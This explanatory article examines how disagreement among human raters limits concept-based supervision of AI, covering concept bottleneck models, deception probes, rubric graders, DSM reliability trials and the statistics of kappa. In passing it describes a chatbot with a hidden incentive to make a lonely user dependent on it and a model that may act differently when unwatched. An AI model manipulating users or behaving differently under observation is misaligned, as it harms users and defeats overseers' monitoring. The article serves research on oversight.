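# How Disagreement Between Human Raters Limits the Supervision of AI Through Named Concepts

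## Supervising a model through concepts that people name

Concept-based supervision means checking, explaining or correcting an AI model's decisions through features that people have names for, such as whether a reply is deceptive or an x-ray shows a bone spur. These features are called concepts, and a person can mark each one as present, absent or present to a degree. The people who do this are called raters, though in some systems another AI model does the rating. The approach relies on raters applying a name in roughly the same way, but they often do not.

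Suppose a company runs a monitor over its chatbot's replies. A user writes that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can be the one place the user comes to, since it knows the user is introverted. The monitor gives this reply a high score on "manipulates the user" and flags it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange to illustrate a chatbot with a hidden incentive to make people depend on it. In the same paper, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the same score in six of them (35.3%). When they named the tactic in a single turn (guilt, flattery, scarcity and so on), they chose the same label in 55.1% of 98 turns.

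Many of the mismatched scores were probably close, because Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and here gives partial credit for close ratings. But a monitor usually has a cut-off. If it flags every reply that scores 4 or higher, two raters who give the same reply a 3 and a 4 disagree about whether it should be flagged, and the company has no settled answer to check the monitor against.

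Raters can agree when they judge manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports alphas between 0.91 and 1 for raters who looked for a short list of tactics in companion apps' farewell messages. The two raters in the study by Shen and colleagues agreed much more on a narrower question, whether the chatbot was pursuing its hidden incentive. Their scores on that question matched in 76.5% of conversations.

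### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave concept-based supervision its standard form, building on earlier systems for recognising faces and animals. A concept bottleneck model reaches its decision in two steps:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

The function g turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and f computes the decision y from c alone. In the paper's main example, x is a knee x-ray, c holds ten scores for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis.

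Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the decision. A developer can train g and f separately, so that f learns from the raters' concept labels, or train f on the scores that g produces. A developer can also train both at once, with a weight that sets how much accuracy on the concepts counts relative to accuracy on the decision. When Koh and colleagues set this weight very low on the knee task, the concept scores drifted away from their labels, and replacing the scores with the correct values made the predicted grades slightly worse.

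In an intervention, a person corrects a predicted concept and the model recalculates its decision without retraining. This normally helps, and it is the main attraction of the design. Suppose the scan shows a bone spur but g has scored it as absent. A radiologist changes that entry to "present", f runs again, and the severity grade may rise. In a simulation on the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

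In that simulation, an "oracle" supplied the corrections instead of a radiologist, meaning that the researchers looked up the concept's value in the dataset and treated it as true. Most of those values recorded one radiologist's reading rather than a consensus. On a second task, identifying birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the raters' labels were so noisy that the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, the researchers gave every crow that label. They describe their bird results as optimistic partly for this reason.

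Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, object to the oracle assumption. A doctor may be unsure whether a scan shows a lesion, and a bird's tail may be out of view. They let people enter a probability instead of a yes or no, and found that models trained only on labels given with certainty handled these corrections poorly. Disagreement causes a related problem even when everyone is certain. If one reviewer lowers the monitor's "manipulates the user" score to zero, f releases the reply, even though another reviewer might have left the score unchanged.

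In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) later applied the design to a language model, using a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Labelling by hand was infeasible at that scale, so they collected free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the library and trained an annotator model to label over a trillion tokens of text. Their model also has an unnamed channel for information the library misses, so part of each prediction can bypass the named concepts.

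### Probes, internal features and rubric graders

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output, and returns a score for one concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one. The developer collects texts with yes-or-no labels, runs them through the language model, records the activations at a middle layer and fits the classifier to the labels. When a new prompt scores above a threshold, the operator can step in. Google uses such probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, and they require little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

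A probe's meaning comes from its training labels, whatever name the developer gives it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on transcripts labeled as falsehoods or not. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. In one training set it describes, the model answered questions about where cities are after a system prompt told it to be honest or deceptive, so nobody had to judge an ambiguous reply.

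Researchers find the internal features of a language model first and name them afterwards. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. These networks break a model's activations into a small number of active features, here from a pool of up to 34 million. The researchers then studied the texts on which a feature was active and proposed a name for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For some features, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the name fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different test, in which one model describes a feature and a second model tries to predict from the description where the feature will be active.

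A rubric grader is a language model that applies written instructions to a reply and returns a label or score. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used Gemini-3-Flash as a rubric grader to label conversations with AI companions, and checked it on 300 exchanges that two of the authors had labelled by hand. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the two authors, 0.70 between Gemini and one author, and 0.59 between Gemini and the other. Whether the grader appears better or worse than a second human rater therefore depends on which author's labels are treated as correct.

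*CogManip* (2026) ran a larger check of an AI judge, on 1,680 dialogues scored for manipulation. Some human raters used scores from 0 to 120, while the judge's scores fell mostly between 20 and 40. After rescaling everyone's scores to the same average and spread, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 and took it as strong evidence for the judge. That seems generous, because the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, even after the rescaling removed differences in how harshly people score.

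The methods need people at different points:

| Method | Training | Naming | Testing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Raters, or an annotator model, label the concepts in each example | The developer lists the concepts beforehand | The developer compares predicted concepts with fresh labels | A person changes a concept score and the model recalculates |
| Probe | Raters or the experimental set-up supply labels | The name comes with the labels | The developer compares scores with fresh labels | The developer relabels examples and retrains |
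| Internal feature | No concept labels | A person or model names the feature after seeing examples | A person or model judges whether the name fits | An operator strengthens or weakens the feature, trusting its name |
| Rubric grader | Often no new labels | The rubric's author defines the concept | Raters label a sample for comparison | A person overrules the grade or rewrites the rubric |

### Reliability, validity and three kinds of ceiling

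Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree, and validity is how well a label captures what it is meant to capture. Kappa and alpha measure only reliability, and the right measure depends on the kind of label and on how rare the concept is (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

Raters can agree on a label (high reliability) even when it does not measure what the overseer wants to detect (low validity). For example, two raters will rarely disagree about whether a chatbot's statements about geography are false. But these labels are a poor guide to strategic deception, since a model can make an honest mistake or mislead someone with true statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.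 They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples that they can confidently label by this definition. Low reliability does limit validity, because when two raters give opposite yes-or-no labels to the same reply, at least one label is wrong, provided the question has a right answer.

Machine learning researchers often say that disagreement between raters limits what a model can achieve. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea, quoting six statements of it from published papers, and found no authoritative source behind them. One statement is about "our ability to measure automated performance", and another is about "the accuracy of any classifier". These are separate claims, and someone supervising a model needs to add a third.

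**A ceiling on measured agreement.** Most evaluations score a model by its agreement with the raters' labels. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) states precisely, and rejects, the usual claim that a model cannot agree with a rater more than two raters agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* makes a looser claim, that agreement between raters approximates the upper limit. Any such ceiling is specific to a particular group of raters. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this explicit by limiting its calculation to models that predict labels from the same input and the same population of raters.

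**A ceiling on accuracy about the truth.** A knee either has a bone spur or doesn't, regardless of what two radiologists write down, so a model could in principle be right more often than either of them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) separates agreement from accuracy by treating the true label as unobserved. It then uses the agreement between raters to calculate an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy, but this limit doesn't apply to the model. For a concept like "manipulates the user", it is harder to say what the truth would consist of, beyond the judgement of careful and well-informed people. Anyone who claims a ceiling on accuracy for such a concept first has to say what would make an answer correct.

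Disagreement over what a concept means limits what an overseer can learn from a model or correct in it. A monitor can do well against the labels it is tested on and still be of little use to the person reading its scores. If the raters who labelled the training data counted flattery as manipulation and the overseer does not, a high manipulation score is less informative to the overseer than it appears. Interventions have the same problem, because the overseer enters a value using one sense of the word and f learned to use it in another. Plain errors in the training labels also do damage. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the concept labels at random before training. Correcting every concept afterwards brought accuracy to only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels.

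### The comparison with psychiatry

Psychiatrists have worked with disputed labels for much longer than AI developers have. Most psychiatric diagnoses rest on what patients report and how they behave, and few have a laboratory test that could settle a disagreement between two clinicians. In 1980, the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's influential *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) made wide use of operational criteria, which are explicit rules for what a clinician must observe before applying a label. For example, the current edition's criteria for a major depressive episode require, among other conditions, at least five of nine listed symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure.

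A rater with a rubric for manipulation is in much the same position as a clinician with the DSM. Both apply a written definition to a case, and neither has an objective test to confirm the judgment. Psychiatrists have spent decades measuring how often clinicians agree, revising the categories, and measuring again. They have also argued at length over whether tighter criteria increased agreement but made the diagnoses less valid. Rewriting a rubric until raters agree could likewise make it less valid.

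The comparison is weaker for the cases being labeled. In a test-retest design, two clinicians interview and diagnose the same person on separate occasions. The patient may have improved in the meantime, or may tell the story differently the second time, so a change of diagnosis does not by itself show that the clinicians apply the category differently. A chatbot's reply stays the same, so a hundred raters can read identical copies. A researcher can also run experiments that are impossible with a patient, such as deleting one sentence to see whether the label changes, or running the same prompt many times to find out how typical the reply was.

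Reruns are less helpful when the concept refers to a model's beliefs or intentions, as deception does. Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in closely related counterfactual situations, but warn that its beliefs depend on context far more than those of a person or an animal. A new prompt may change the belief the researcher hoped to measure, or lead the model into role-play. The rerun then has the same weakness as a second interview with a patient whose condition has changed.

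## Designing a study of whether raters agree

To test whether raters agree about a concept, a researcher gives the same cases to two or more raters and compares their labels. The researcher must first choose the cases, the raters, the evidence each rater sees, whether raters know one another's answers, and how many ratings to collect per case. Any of these choices can raise or lower the agreement score even when the concept's definition stays the same. The clearest evidence of this comes from psychiatry, because the American Psychiatric Association tested successive editions of the DSM in field trials with very different designs.

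### The DSM-III and DSM-5 field trials

The researchers who ran the DSM-III trials in the late 1970s wanted to show that explicit criteria make diagnoses more reliable. Pairs of clinicians diagnosed patients in ordinary clinics. Both clinicians rated the same interview for about a third of the patients, and the second clinician held a new interview for the rest. Kappa across the major disorders was 0.66 for patients interviewed twice. Spitzer and Williams, who had run the trials, cite that figure with Endicott in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012) as proof that clinicians can reach at least 0.6 in real practice.

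The DSM-5 team published a reply to their letter that gives reasons to distrust the 0.66. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted them to report every result and to reach their diagnoses separately. A clinician who picks clear cases, or who has heard a colleague's opinion, will agree with that colleague more often. The samples were also tiny. Only three diagnostic categories had 25 or more cases, and each of the four perfect kappas of 1.00 rested on three cases or fewer. (The DSM-5 team's own papers elsewhere describe the DSM-III sampling as random, which is hard to reconcile with this account.)

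The DSM-5 field trials relied much less on trust. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes how seven adult and four child centres screened every patient who came in for a routine visit. They sorted the patients into groups, called strata, by existing diagnosis or symptoms, and sampled from each. The researchers randomly assigned each sampled patient to two clinicians who had never met the patient. The clinicians interviewed the patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the patient's stratum or the other's diagnosis. In total, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of the patients returned for the second interview.

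Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report usable results for 23 diagnoses, counting adult and child versions separately. Five had kappas of 0.60 to 0.79, nine had 0.40 to 0.59, six had 0.20 to 0.39 and three were below 0.20. Psychiatrists dispute which of these values are good enough, but the spread between centres is a problem on any standard:

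| Adult diagnosis | All centres | Highest centre | Lowest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.69 (Houston) | 0.63 (Dallas) |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73 (Mayo Clinic) | 0.27 (San Antonio) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75 (Toronto) | 0.34 (Houston) |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.76 (Mayo Clinic) | 0.18 (Los Angeles) |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.42 (Los Angeles) | 0.13 (San Antonio) |

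Bipolar I disorder was about equally common at the Mayo Clinic and in San Antonio (25% and 28% of patients), so its base rate doesn't explain the gap in agreement. A researcher who had studied only one site would have called the diagnosis either reliable or nearly useless, depending on the site.

The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain its kappa of 0.28. Regier and colleagues use this result to gauge how much the stricter design lowered scores. The comparison is rough because the trials differed in several ways at once.

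### Which cases to include

Between these two sets of trials, the DSM-IV researchers picked patients who were likely to have the disorder being studied and left out those with confusing symptoms or several disorders. Clarke and colleagues expect this selection to raise kappa, but it also makes the result less relevant to an ordinary clinic. At the Houston centre, only a minority of patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had just one of the four.

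The severity of cases also affects agreement. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis new to DSM-5, had a kappa of 0.49 at a centre that drew mostly on inpatients, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two that drew mostly on outpatients. Regier and colleagues infer that clinicians recognise the disorder more reliably when it is severe.

The choice of cases can strongly affect how much agreement a study finds, even when the raters come from the same pool. For *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted nine case descriptions and randomly assigned two to each of 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Of the doctors given one case, 94% chose bipolar disorder. Of those given another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, the answer the researchers had intended. A study that used only cases like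 the first would find near-consensus.

A purely random sample avoids this kind of selection but contains few examples of anything rare. Clarke and colleagues calculated that to estimate kappa with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) below 0.1 for a diagnosis that 5% of patients have, a centre would need 28 patients with the diagnosis, and so about 560 in total. Dividing patients into strata reduces the total needed, because researchers can oversample the rare diagnoses. At the Dallas centre, the antisocial personality disorder stratum held about 5% of the screened patients but 11% of those who completed both interviews, while the depression stratum held 40% of the screened patients and 13% of those interviewed twice. When the researchers calculated kappa, they weighted each stratum by its share of the clinic's patients so that oversampling did not distort the result.

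The same method works for transcripts. Suppose a company has 100,000 chatbot conversations, and its monitor gives 1,000 of them a high score for manipulation. Two raters each label the same 300 high-scoring and 300 low-scoring conversations, and they disagree on 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. Pooling the 600 conversations gives a disagreement rate of 10.5%, but weighting the groups by their true sizes gives about 1.2%. The company should report both the 1.2%, which estimates disagreement across all its conversations, and the 20%, which estimates disagreement on the ones its monitor flags.

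If the company had labelled only the flagged conversations, it would have missed most of the disagreements, because in this example the low-scoring conversations contain about 990 and the high-scoring ones about 200. It also could not have found out what the monitor overlooks.

Filtering can also change how raters behave. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images in blocks with different shares of positive cases. As the share rose, raters missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms. Raters who read only flagged conversations may therefore find manipulation too readily, while those who read ordinary traffic may overlook it. Weighting corrects the mix of cases but not this shift in the raters' threshold. A careful researcher would shuffle the strata together, avoid telling raters where a conversation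 came from, and, if money allows, include enough ordinary conversations to keep positives fairly uncommon.

### Who rates

The raters in a study should resemble the people who will use the labels. The DSM-5 trials used psychiatrists, trainees, psychologists, social workers and nurses, and gave them about four hours of standard training, roughly what any clinician could get after the manual came out. The DSM-IV trials used diagnosticians thoroughly trained in a particular interview. Both choices are defensible, but a hospital can learn little from the DSM-IV figure about how well its own staff would agree.

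AI researchers often label the test sample themselves, as two authors did when checking the grader of companion chatbots described earlier. People who wrote a rubric together have usually settled many borderline cases in conversation. Their agreement shows that a shared understanding is possible, but not that a newly hired reviewer could get it from the written rubric.

Using more senior raters may not improve agreement. Boberg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among both trainees and other doctors, a difference that could easily be chance, and years of experience made no clear difference either. Seniority therefore may not explain why agreement on bipolar disorder was higher at the Mayo Clinic, where just over half of the clinicians were board-certified psychiatrists, than in San Antonio, where about a quarter were.

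If the same two raters label every case, the study measures only how well those two people agree. Each DSM-5 centre instead recruited at least eight clinicians and drew two at random for each patient, which gives an estimate of how well a typical pair at that centre agrees. A company with several review teams could do the same within each team and report the results separately, since a team may develop habits that its own members don't notice.

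### What each rater sees

In a study of agreement, two clinicians can judge the same interview, or each can conduct a separate one. *Method Matters* (Chmielewski and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches using the same diagnoses and the same structured interview. The mean kappa was 0.80 when a second rater listened to a recording of the first interview, and 0.47 when a second clinician interviewed the patient again. The first figure resembles the results of the DSM-IV trials, in which the second clinician often watched a videotape, and the second resembles those of the DSM-5 trials.

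Chmielewski and colleagues used questionnaires to check whether diagnoses differed because patients had changed between interviews. Patients' own reports of their symptoms were highly stable, and changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis. This suggests that the disagreement came from the interviews themselves. A person listening to a recording hears only the first interviewer's questions and the patient's answers, whereas a second interviewer may follow up on a remark that the first let pass. The recording method leaves out this source of disagreement, so it overstates how often two clinicians would reach the same diagnosis from separate interviews.

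*The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out that a patient interviewed a second time may remember the first conversation and try to give matching answers, or deliberately give different ones. A single interview is also limited evidence for a diagnosis, even in a well-designed study. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the trials did not test how much reliability improves when one clinician follows a patient over time.

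Standardising the questions seems to improve agreement. Xie and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, May 2026) conducted a meta-analysis of studies that repeated a standardised diagnostic interview with the same people. According to HealthDay (2026), they combined 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found a pooled kappa of 0.69, well above most of the DSM-5 results. A standardised interview fixes much of what the clinician asks, whereas the DSM-5 clinicians conducted their usual interviews and then filled in a checklist. Both sets of studies used repeated interviews, so the difference does not come from recordings.

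The mix of diagnoses also explains part of the gap. More than half of the estimates in the meta-analysis concerned substance use disorders, where kappa averaged 0.72. It averaged 0.65 for other mental disorders, which is a fairer comparison with the DSM-5 trials. Using a fixed set of questions doesn't guarantee high agreement. Chmielewski and colleagues used a structured interview and still got 0.47. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 volunteers took the same interview twice, about nine days apart, and kappa ranged from 0.90 for PTSD down to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

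Giving everyone identical evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. The doctors in the study by Boberg and colleagues read the same written cases, yet alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Differences in interviewing can't explain any of this disagreement, because there were no interviews. The set-up may explain some of it, since four of the nine cases were of schizophrenia or a related disorder, which the researchers expected to be difficult, and nobody told the doctors to work through the official criteria.

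Most studies of AI labels resemble the recording method, because two raters read the same transcript. This design is right only if the overseer will also work from a finished transcript rather than investigate the model. Suppose two auditors write their own prompts to decide whether a model is deceptive. One may ask the model about its instructions, while the other tests whether its answers change when the prompt suggests that nobody is watching. A researcher who wants to measure how often such audits reach the same conclusion has to let the auditors work separately from the start. Having the second auditor read the first one's logs would repeat the mistake that Chmielewski and colleagues identified.

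AI researchers can go a step further than psychiatrists and separate the two sources of disagreement. Two auditors each investigate alone and record a judgement, then read and judge each other's logs. If they agree when reading the same log but disagree after their own investigations, they need a better protocol for gathering evidence. If they disagree about the same log, the problem is the concept or how they apply it.

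Smaller differences in what raters see also matter. A reply that looks friendly on its own may look manipulative to a rater who has read the model's hidden instructions. A study should therefore show raters the same information the overseer will have, and state whether they saw the whole conversation, the system prompt and the model's written reasoning.

### Keeping the ratings independent

Two ratings count as separate evidence only if the raters judged independently. In a labelling project, raters can lose this independence if they share a chat channel, see the previous label, or see a monitor's score on the page. Preventing all three takes little effort and corresponds to the blinding in the DSM-5 trials.

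To save time, many teams now show raters a language model's suggested label, which makes agreement harder to interpret. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites earlier research in which such suggestions increased agreement, and other work in which people anchored on a model's output, meaning that they stayed close to it. Two raters may therefore agree because the suggestion helped them notice something they would both have missed, or because they both simply accepted it.

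To see how large the second effect could be, suppose two raters working alone agree on 60% of replies, and each also agrees with the model 60% of the time. If they are then shown the model's label, and each independently accepts it without thinking on a random half of the replies, their agreement with each other rises to 70%, although neither understands the concept any better. Their agreement with the model rises to 80%, so anyone who uses these labels to evaluate the model will conclude that it has improved.

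A study of agreement should collect labels without showing raters any suggestions. If reviewers will see suggestions in their daily work, the researcher can show them to a random half of the raters and compare the two groups. The researcher can also plant some wrong suggestions and count how often raters accept them.

### How many ratings each case gets

A study that collects 1,000 ratings could get two ratings on each of 500 conversations or 20 on each of 50. The better split depends on how the labels will be used.

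The number of cases usually matters most when estimating agreement on a rare concept because, as Clarke and colleagues explained, kappa is mostly noise when there are too few positives. Two ratings per case are enough to calculate kappa. For training data, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, cite earlier work that also favours more cases, with a single label each.

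They study a different task, comparing two AI models against human ratings, and there the answer can reverse. They fitted a simulation to real datasets, including one of toxic comments. One simulated model matched the human ratings perfectly and another was slightly worse, and they measured how much data a statistical test needed to tell the two apart. When the test used the average distance between a model's ratings and the human average, it needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items. This test depends directly on each item's average rating, which extra ratings make more stable. When the test only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a small shift in an average rarely changes which model is closer.

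Such numbers are far beyond what most projects collect. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Forest vs Tree*. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, though almost always with more than ten ratings per item. That leaves fewer than 100 items, far too few to learn much about a concept present in 1% of conversations unless the researcher oversamples it.

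Both of these studies treated ratings of different items as unrelated. In practice, one person labels many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this using datasets that record who gave each rating. In one dataset, the same raters had labelled toxic comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in the models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A project that discards rater identities cannot make this correction and will overstate the certainty of its results. Spreading each person's work across many batches should reduce the problem.

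Each extra rating can add much less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it from the other two, which they revealed one at a time. Across three datasets, the first revealed label improved the prediction roughly three times as much as the second. This supports two ratings as a default, though three raters per utterance are too few to estimate what a tenth would add.

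Extra ratings can do harm if labels are decided by majority vote. Voting removes errors that fewer than half of the raters make, but it makes errors more frequent when most raters make them. If each rater independently misses 60% of real cases, a majority of three misses 65% and a majority of seven misses 71%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports an experiment in which individual raters missed more than half of the positives when only 10% of the images were positive, and pooling their votes did not reduce the miss rate as it did in most other conditions.

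A team supervising a chatbot could reasonably split its budget between two blind ratings on each of several hundred conversations, drawn from every range of the monitor's scores, and then ten or more ratings on each of a few dozen of those, including some on which the first two raters agreed. The larger sample shows how often people disagree in ordinary use, and the smaller one can show whether a disputed conversation divides raters generally or whether one of the first two was an outlier.

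## Calculating kappa and deciding what value is good enough

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the percentage of cases they label the same way. That percentage can be high even if neither rater reads the cases. If each labels a random 95% of replies "not manipulative", they will agree on about 90% of all replies. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### Working out kappa

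The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the difference between the raters' agreement and chance agreement, divided by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement. A kappa of 0.5 therefore means the raters' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

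Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot replies and decide whether each one manipulates the user. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

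Chance agreement depends on how often each rater says yes. In Table A, each says yes to 50 replies. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would say yes to 25% of the replies (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no to another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

In Table B, each rater says yes to only 10 replies. Random answers would match on yes for 1% of the replies (0.1 × 0.1) and on no for 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

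### The base-rate problem

The raters disagree about ten replies in each table, but kappa is nearly twice as high in Table A because they find manipulation more often there. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show the size of this effect across a range of invented tables.

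Real evaluations of AI produce the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411. It follows that any two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which labels reports of AI harms, one annotator gave every item in some subsets the same label, and kappa was exactly 0. Kappa is always 0 when one rater never varies, because observed and chance agreement are then equal whatever the other rater does.

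But a low base rate doesn't always lower kappa. Suppose someone adds 400 replies about the weather to Table A, and both raters correctly say no to all of them. The base rate falls from 50% to 10%, but kappa rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The effect depends on whether the extra negative cases are easy.

Psychiatric studies have found both lower and higher kappa in groups where a diagnosis is rarer. Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, describe a study in which trained interviewers reached an average kappa of 0.61 with psychiatric patients but only 0.37 with people from the community, among whom disorders are rarer. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, found the opposite when they compared two editions' rules for diagnosing drug dependence in 370 substance users. For opiates, kappa was 0.90 in the whole sample, where about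 one person in six qualified for the diagnosis, and 0.73 among people with at least one symptom, most of whom qualified. The whole sample included people who had never used opiates, whom both sets of rules easily excluded.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second oddity, that kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they say yes. Suppose the first rater says yes and the second says no in all ten disputed replies in Table B. The first rater then finds manipulation in 15 replies and the second in only 5, yet kappa rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. When raters apply a concept at very different rates, the problem needs to be fixed, so a report should give each rater's rate of yes answers beside kappa.

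### Two alternatives to kappa

Most proposed replacements keep the formula and change the estimate of chance agreement. The prevalence-adjusted score sets chance agreement to 50% for yes-or-no labels, however rare the concept is. The formula then simplifies to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.80 for both tables.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, called AC1. If p is the average share of yes answers, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p). This is 50% in Table A and 18% in Table B, so AC1 is 0.80 for Table A and 0.88 for Table B. As a concept becomes rarer, the estimate of chance agreement approaches 100% in kappa and 0% in AC1.

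Gwet objects to kappa because it treats every rating as though the rater might have guessed, as Moons and Vandervieren explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025). Raters in Table B probably recognised most of the 85 harmless replies without guessing, so 82% looks far too high as an estimate of chance agreement. In *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), Gwet adds that kappa's sensitivity to base rates makes it unstable and hard to interpret.

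### Is kappa unfair to rare concepts?

Critics call kappa unfair because it can fall when a label is rare, even if the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two raters each label 95% of manipulative replies and 95% of harmless replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the replies are manipulative, their kappa is 0.81. If 5% are manipulative, it is 0.45, and if 1% are, it is 0.14. A company comparing these scores might conclude that the raters with the lowest kappa needed retraining, even though all the raters were equally accurate.

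But their labels really are worse in the last two groups. When 5% of replies are manipulative, half of the replies that either rater flags are harmless, because a small error rate on a large number of harmless replies produces many false alarms. The statistician Helena Kraemer defends kappa on similar grounds. According to Moons and Vandervieren, she and her colleagues hold that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the people or things it sorts are nearly all alike.

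Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed calculating agreement separately for yes and no answers. Positive agreement is the chance that when one rater says yes to a case, the other does too. It is 90% in Table A. In Table B, the two raters give 20 yes answers in total, but the other rater also said yes for only 10 of them, so positive agreement is 50%.

A third invented table shows how much the alternatives can hide. In Table C, both raters say no to 90 replies, and each says yes to five replies that the other considers harmless:

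| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Prevalence-adjusted score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The two raters in Table C never label the same reply manipulative, but AC1 is higher there than in either of the other tables. Shankar and Bangdiwala tested a similar table, in which the raters agreed on only one of the two labels, and considered it a strength that AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement. Staying close to observed agreement is reasonable if the purpose is to confirm that most items are fine, but it's a bad property for a monitor meant to find the few that aren't.

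Kappa is therefore the better default for rare concepts that matter, provided that the report also gives the base rate and positive agreement. AC1 can be high even when annotators often disagree about which cases are positive. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, AC1 was 0.846 on the question that annotators rarely answered with yes, but the same data imply that when one annotator said yes, another agreed only about 48% of the time.

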